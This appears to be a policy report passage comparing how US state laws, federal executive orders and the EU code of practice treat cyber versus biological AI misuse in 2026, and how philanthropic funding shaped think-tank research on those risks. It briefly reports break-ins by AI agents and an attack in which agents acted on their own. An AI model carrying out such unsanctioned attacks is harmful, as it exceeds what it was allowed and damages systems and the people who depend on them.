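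Cyber incidents still prompted most of the action. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies amid a series of break-ins by AI agents. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early 2027. Its members first met at the end of the month, and one of their tasks was to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. At the end of 2026, the accord was the administration's latest joint statement on AI threats, and it listed both dangers without ranking them.

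### One legal scale for two dangers

State legislators have had to define catastrophe more precisely than the White House has. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the table includes it because it treated cyber and biological misuse differently from how SB 53, the law he signed a year later, treats them. New York's law is the RAISE Act. Companies can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

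| Text | Level of harm | Biological route | Cyber route |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or for cyber $500 million in damage | Making or using a weapon | A model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon | A model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
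| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Making or using a weapon | A model, without meaningful human intervention, does what would be a crime for a person |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | Making attacks easier or more harmful | Making large attacks easier or more harmful |

The state thresholds balance deaths and dollars better than the Forecasting Research Institute and MIT surveys do. If a life is worth $10 million, California's threshold of 50 deaths is equivalent to $500 million, half its financial threshold, and New York's original threshold of 100 deaths is equivalent to its original financial threshold of $1 billion.

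Serious injuries count as much as deaths, which makes it easier for an outbreak to qualify. For economic harm, California counts only damage to or loss of property, so a court might exclude the sales a company loses while its computers are down. Lost business made up much of the damage from NotPetya.

California's SB 53 also defines biological and cyber dangers differently. It covers ordinary misuse in biology, where a model helps a person make a weapon, but its cyber provision covers an attack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The criminals in Joyce's example used AI as an assistant, so the cyber provision might not have applied even if their exploit had caused billions of dollars in damage. The vetoed bill would also have covered precise instructions for a cyberattack.

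California's law therefore fits the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents acted on their own, better than attacks by the hacking gangs that most worry cyber analysts. Legislators may have wanted to avoid holding developers responsible for every criminal who uses a coding assistant. That concern is smaller in biology, because few customers have a legitimate need for expert help with weapons.

New York later amended its law, bringing it much closer to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. The EU took a different approach, requiring companies that sign its code to assess four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The companies set their own levels of acceptable risk, and the code has no threshold for deaths or dollar losses that a risk must meet to qualify.

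None of these texts ranks cyber against biology. California's definition counts both a cyberattack that causes $1.1 billion in damage and an epidemic that kills 60 million people as catastrophic. That is reasonable in a law that sets minimum duties, but it does not help a company decide which danger should get more of its safety budget. The state definitions may not last. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that members of both parties in Congress had drafted a bill to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

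### Analysts or a single model?

The shift in focus to cyber misuse may have happened because analysts persuaded officials that it deserved priority, or because Mythos alarmed officials who had not been following the debate.

| Federal text | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Lower reporting threshold, DNA screening | Reports on models' hacking ability, trials of AI for defence |
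| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Model tests, DNA screening | Model tests, defence of infrastructure |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Only basis for covering a model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies to monitor | Companies to monitor, and to stop models hacking |

In testimony, analysts' advice did not move towards cyber before the government did, as it should have if analysts had caused the change. Matheny named both dangers, Alstott stressed biology, and Murdick gave more weight to present threats but did not recommend putting cyber first. Pannu asked Congress to do more about biology six months before the June order. CSIS's call to strengthen cyber defences within months came after Mythos was announced, since it used the model as a main example. Kratsios, who put cyber first in May 2026, also spoke after the announcement.

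The evidence for Mythos's influence is stronger. The White House had a draft order ready within about two months of the announcement, and Frazier names the official who pushed for it and the models that worried him. The order also resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos, since it provides for government-approved partners, early access and a clearinghouse for patches.

The Mythos model was probably not the only cause of the June order. The administration had been interested in cyber defence before Mythos, and Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order On Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026) links the order to the cybersecurity recommendations in the Action Plan. But the plan also had a section on biosecurity, so Mythos can better explain why the order took up only cybersecurity.

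The other reason is that Bessent was also worried about GPT-5.5, and if Meserole is right about the trend, some other model would soon have reached abilities similar to those of Mythos. Without Mythos, the government would probably still have turned to cyber risks, but perhaps months later and with a different plan. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of debate inside the administration, which suggests that Mythos gave one side of that debate the evidence it needed.

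Analysts may have influenced policy more slowly. For three years they had told officials that models could have dangerous abilities and should be tested before release. In 2023, Alstott wanted independent assessments before developers deployed a model. The June order offers a weaker, voluntary version that covers only cyber. Nobody has documented a link between the two, but officials who need a plan quickly often use an existing one.

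If officials turned to cyber because they had compared its dangers with those of biology, a new comparison, with better estimates or a larger laboratory trial, might change their minds. If they were responding to a striking demonstration, better estimates may do little until there is a similar demonstration in biology. A company can publish patches to show that its model found thousands of software flaws, but it can't safely give an equally vivid proof that its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

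### What stayed biological

Controls on synthetic DNA stayed on the policy agenda through every change of emphasis. Biden's government issued a screening framework in 2024, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in Science that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise from biosecurity experts". If these are the rules Trump ordered, they came more than a year after his deadline.

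Matheny, Alstott, Murdick and Pannu had all called for stronger biosecurity, and all but Matheny had called specifically for controls on synthetic DNA. The new rules followed their testimony, but so many others had asked for the same thing that it would be hard to credit the decision to any one of them. Pannu had also wanted a law, which is harder for a later president to reverse than an administration's policy.

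The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the government has been reviving its biosecurity work because of fears about AI, years after cutting the departments responsible. This shows that an official can issue the more urgent order on cyber and still think biology needs more attention than it has been getting. It also shows why abrupt changes in priorities are harmful, since replacing experienced staff takes longer than replacing an executive order.

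The main loss for biology was the lower reporting threshold for specialised models. In 2024, a developer would have had to report a protein model trained with 10^24 operations to the federal government. Neither California's law nor the June order requires this now, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the order only to models with advanced cyber abilities.

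## How money was divided between the two

Much of the think-tank work on AI misuse has depended on one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics have argued since 2023 that its concerns set the agenda of the think tanks it supports. It favours biology in its structure, with a programme for biosecurity and none for cybersecurity. But its grant records don't show that it paid anyone to rank biology first, and most of its gifts to RAND were not specifically for either domain.

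### What the foundation paid for

The gifts to RAND are the best documented. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the first one in the table. Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, publishes grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the October 2023 gift, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies the foundation's database, lists the last one.

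| Date | Sum | Stated purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| Probably May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging-technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
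| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, a graduate school, a China centre and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

These gifts total $56 million, a quarter of which went to biosecurity. Funding for any work on AI and cyberattacks would have come from the more general gifts. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over at least $46 million of the total.

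People quote different totals for these gifts because they count different ones. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported more than $15 million for that year, counting the April gift and a $10 million biosecurity gift in May. The $14 million in the table is probably that May gift after an increase. In a letter to RAND from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz put the 2023 total at $16 million, which matches the April and October gifts without the biosecurity gift. All three gifts come to at least $26 million.

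Georgetown's CSET, which Dewey Murdick directed when he testified in 2023, received even more. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and provided almost all its funding, according to Politico. CNAS received several grants, including one for $116,744 in October 2020, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*.

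SecureBio depends more directly on the biosecurity programme. A partial list of Open Philanthropy's grants includes three to SecureBio, worth $8 million in total, for general support and work on detecting pathogens early. By contrast, Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a grant of only $37,000, in March 2025, to measure how well a group of experts working together did on SecureBio's virology test. This appears to be the test that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about, so the grant may have paid for the human score in one of the most quoted results about AI and biology.

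Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, many of which have little to do with AI. The partial list has 24 biosecurity grants worth about $32 million. These include $3.7 million for antiviral drug research and $750,000 for a study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air. Such work would also help in a natural pandemic. The list also includes large grants to organisations that advise governments, such as $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

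### Funders that paid for both

The Future of Life Institute funded work on cyber and biology together by supporting the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* and the meetings behind it, which covered biology, cyber, nuclear weapons and military AI. According to the report's funding note, its views are not necessarily the funder's. The institute was also a partner in the project, and the federation thanks the institute's executive director by name. Because the institute campaigns on extreme risks, it might well have encouraged the federation to study catastrophes rather than everyday harms, but it had no evident reason to prefer one of the four subjects.

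AI companies have also funded both domains. The AI Safety Fund, which several of them set up with philanthropists in 2023, invited proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity in a single call. The fund planned to give 8 to 10 projects between $350,000 and $600,000 each, or roughly $3 million to $6 million in all. For cybersecurity, it sought tests of whether models can carry out or defend against attacks that target people, and better ways to forecast how AI will change the number and cost of attacks.

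RAND lists 19 philanthropic supporters of the division that studies AI and biological threats. Besides Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, they include Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on extreme risks, and Founders Pledge, Longview and Effektiv Spenden, which advise donors. The list also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, a much older and broader foundation. RAND could therefore lose one donor and keep others, but many of these donors share an interest in rare, very large disasters.

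### Why a donor may choose biology

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long chosen causes by asking how much harm a problem does, how much others already spend on it, and how far extra money would help. The second criterion, neglectedness, favours biology because companies and governments have enough to lose from cyberattacks that they pay for defence without a donor's help. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about 80 times what Coefficient Giving has spent on biosecurity in total. Hardly any company would earn back the cost of preventing an engineered epidemic, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

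As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country expects to lose $20 billion a year to cyberattacks and $3 billion to engineered epidemics. Suppose also that spending 10 percent more on either defence would prevent 1 percent of the losses from that threat.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses a year | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| Current spending a year | $10 billion | $100 million |
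| Cost of a 10 percent increase | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Losses prevented | $200 million | $30 million |
| Losses prevented per extra dollar | $0.20 | $3 |

A donor with $10 million would do 15 times as much good in biology as in cybersecurity, even though cyberattacks cost this country far more. A donor could therefore fund biology while ranking cyber as the greater danger.

The weak point in this reasoning is its assumption that extra money works equally well in both fields. A field may receive little money because nobody knows how to spend it usefully. If the 10 percent increase prevented only 0.05 percent of the losses from epidemics, an extra dollar in biology would prevent 15 cents of losses, and cyber would be the better choice. The evidence on biological defences isn't precise enough to rule out a difference of this size.

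A donor looking only at total spending on cybersecurity would also miss neglected work within the field, such as volunteers' maintenance of open-source software. Ordinary cyber spending is a poor guide to how many researchers study what AI adds to the danger, which is the relevant comparison for a foundation that funds think tanks.

### New money in 2026

*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, 2026), a forum post from 1 April 2026, announced a new round of funding. The foundation wanted to prevent engineered biological threats and improve the response if prevention failed. One reason it gave was that AI might lower the barriers for people who want new biological weapons. Applications were open until 11 May, while Mythos was turning the government's attention to cyber.

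That timing is consistent with the neglectedness argument. Anthropic was already giving selected companies early access to Mythos, and the June order provided for help to small operators. The more companies and governments do for cyber defence, the less a donor's extra dollar adds there. Grants databases don't record model access, so grants alone understate what AI companies contribute to cyber defence.

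Coefficient Giving's separate call for work on AI governance had closed on 25 January. The foundation said in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected its giving in that area to keep growing in 2026, but that its staff would spend more time looking for important gaps themselves and less on that call. This could lead to better grants, since the best projects don't always have someone ready to apply. It also gives the foundation more say over what researchers study, which critics had complained about since 2023.

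### The charge against the funders

Politico's October 2023 article described a network that ran from think tanks into Congress. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in government and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Fortune (2023) repeated the story and called the influence covert, although Politico had found the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a better-founded complaint. He thought Horizon's role could hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy and wanted full disclosure.

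The critics Politico quoted objected to the foundation's focus on catastrophic risk. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract legislators from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University called the focus on cataclysmic risk speculative science fiction. They were not accusing the foundation of preferring biology to cyber, and their objection covers a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid as well as an engineered pandemic, since both are possible catastrophes that compete for attention with existing harms.

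Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* later reported that more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers thought the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico journalist reported that some RAND employees worried their organisation had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and often gives great weight to possible catastrophes.

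Critics of the early studies on AI and biological weapons accused Open Philanthropy of either supervising research badly or deliberately paying for propaganda, according to a comment in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, an online discussion. The commenter was not sure the accusation was right. One of the disputed studies, by researchers at SecureBio, had no comparison group that used only the internet. The researchers conceded that without one, the study couldn't show that the open models of the time increased the risk, but they stood by their warning about future models. The critics were right about the method, but a missing comparison group is a common mistake in new fields and doesn't show what the funder wanted.

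Cruz's letter made a different accusation, that the 2023 executive order, which RAND had helped draft, was a step towards government control of speech. He asked RAND to name staff whom other organisations had paid. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the money went from the donors to the companies.

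### The replies

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the 2023 gifts did not affect its AI recommendations. He thought analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and AI's other effects at the same time. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that, after the story about the executive order, he described sharing research as part of RAND's purpose. CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources.

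Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said that many of the groups it funds on AI policy don't share its concern about catastrophe. Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. According to a 2022 document that Politico found, the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

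Levine also rejected the suggestion of a financial motive. Critics thought strict licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competitors, but he argued that it would burden those companies most. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Even if money affected Moskovitz's views, it isn't obvious which danger he would prioritise. Fear of either biological misuse or cyberattacks could lead to rules that suit large companies, and fear of cyberattacks would also help Anthropic sell its models for defence.

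### Telling influence from shared belief

A funder that worries about pandemics will look for researchers who share the worry, so the two will agree even if the funder never tries to change what they write. The record of Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift to RAND describes such a choice, since the foundation said that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. Matheny had warned Congress about engineered viruses earlier that year, so the gift can't have caused that warning. But Open Philanthropy had also paid for the launch of CSET, with Matheny as its founding director, so it could have influenced him earlier.

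The Senate hearing of September 2023 is a better test of whether funding determined conclusions. If it did, Murdick of CSET should have been at least as alarmed as Jeff Alstott of RAND about AI's help with biological attacks. Both organisations had millions of dollars from the same foundation, and CSET relied on it for almost all its money, but Alstott was much more alarmed. RAND also published the inconvenient null result of its 2024 experiment on attack planning.

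These examples are evidence against funders dictating findings, but they are less informative about whether funders influence which subjects researchers study. One could measure that influence by counting think tanks' biology and cyber publications before and after they received grants, then comparing the changes with those at similar think tanks that received none. If biology papers rose from 10 to 25 a year at the funded group and from 10 to 18 at the others, the grants might account for about 7 of the 15 extra papers, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

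Other evidence would have to come from the funders and think tanks. Rejected applications would show whether the foundation turned down good proposals from people who doubted the biological risk. Drafts and letters would show whether it asked for changes to conclusions. None of these records would settle whether the conclusions were correct, since any funder, biased or not, can support sound or bad research.

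Officials can account for the funders' influence without resolving the dispute. A foundation that pays for ten reports on biological misuse makes the subject more prominent, even if each author reaches an honest conclusion. If all ten rely on the same laboratory trial, an official has evidence from only one trial about how much AI helps a novice.
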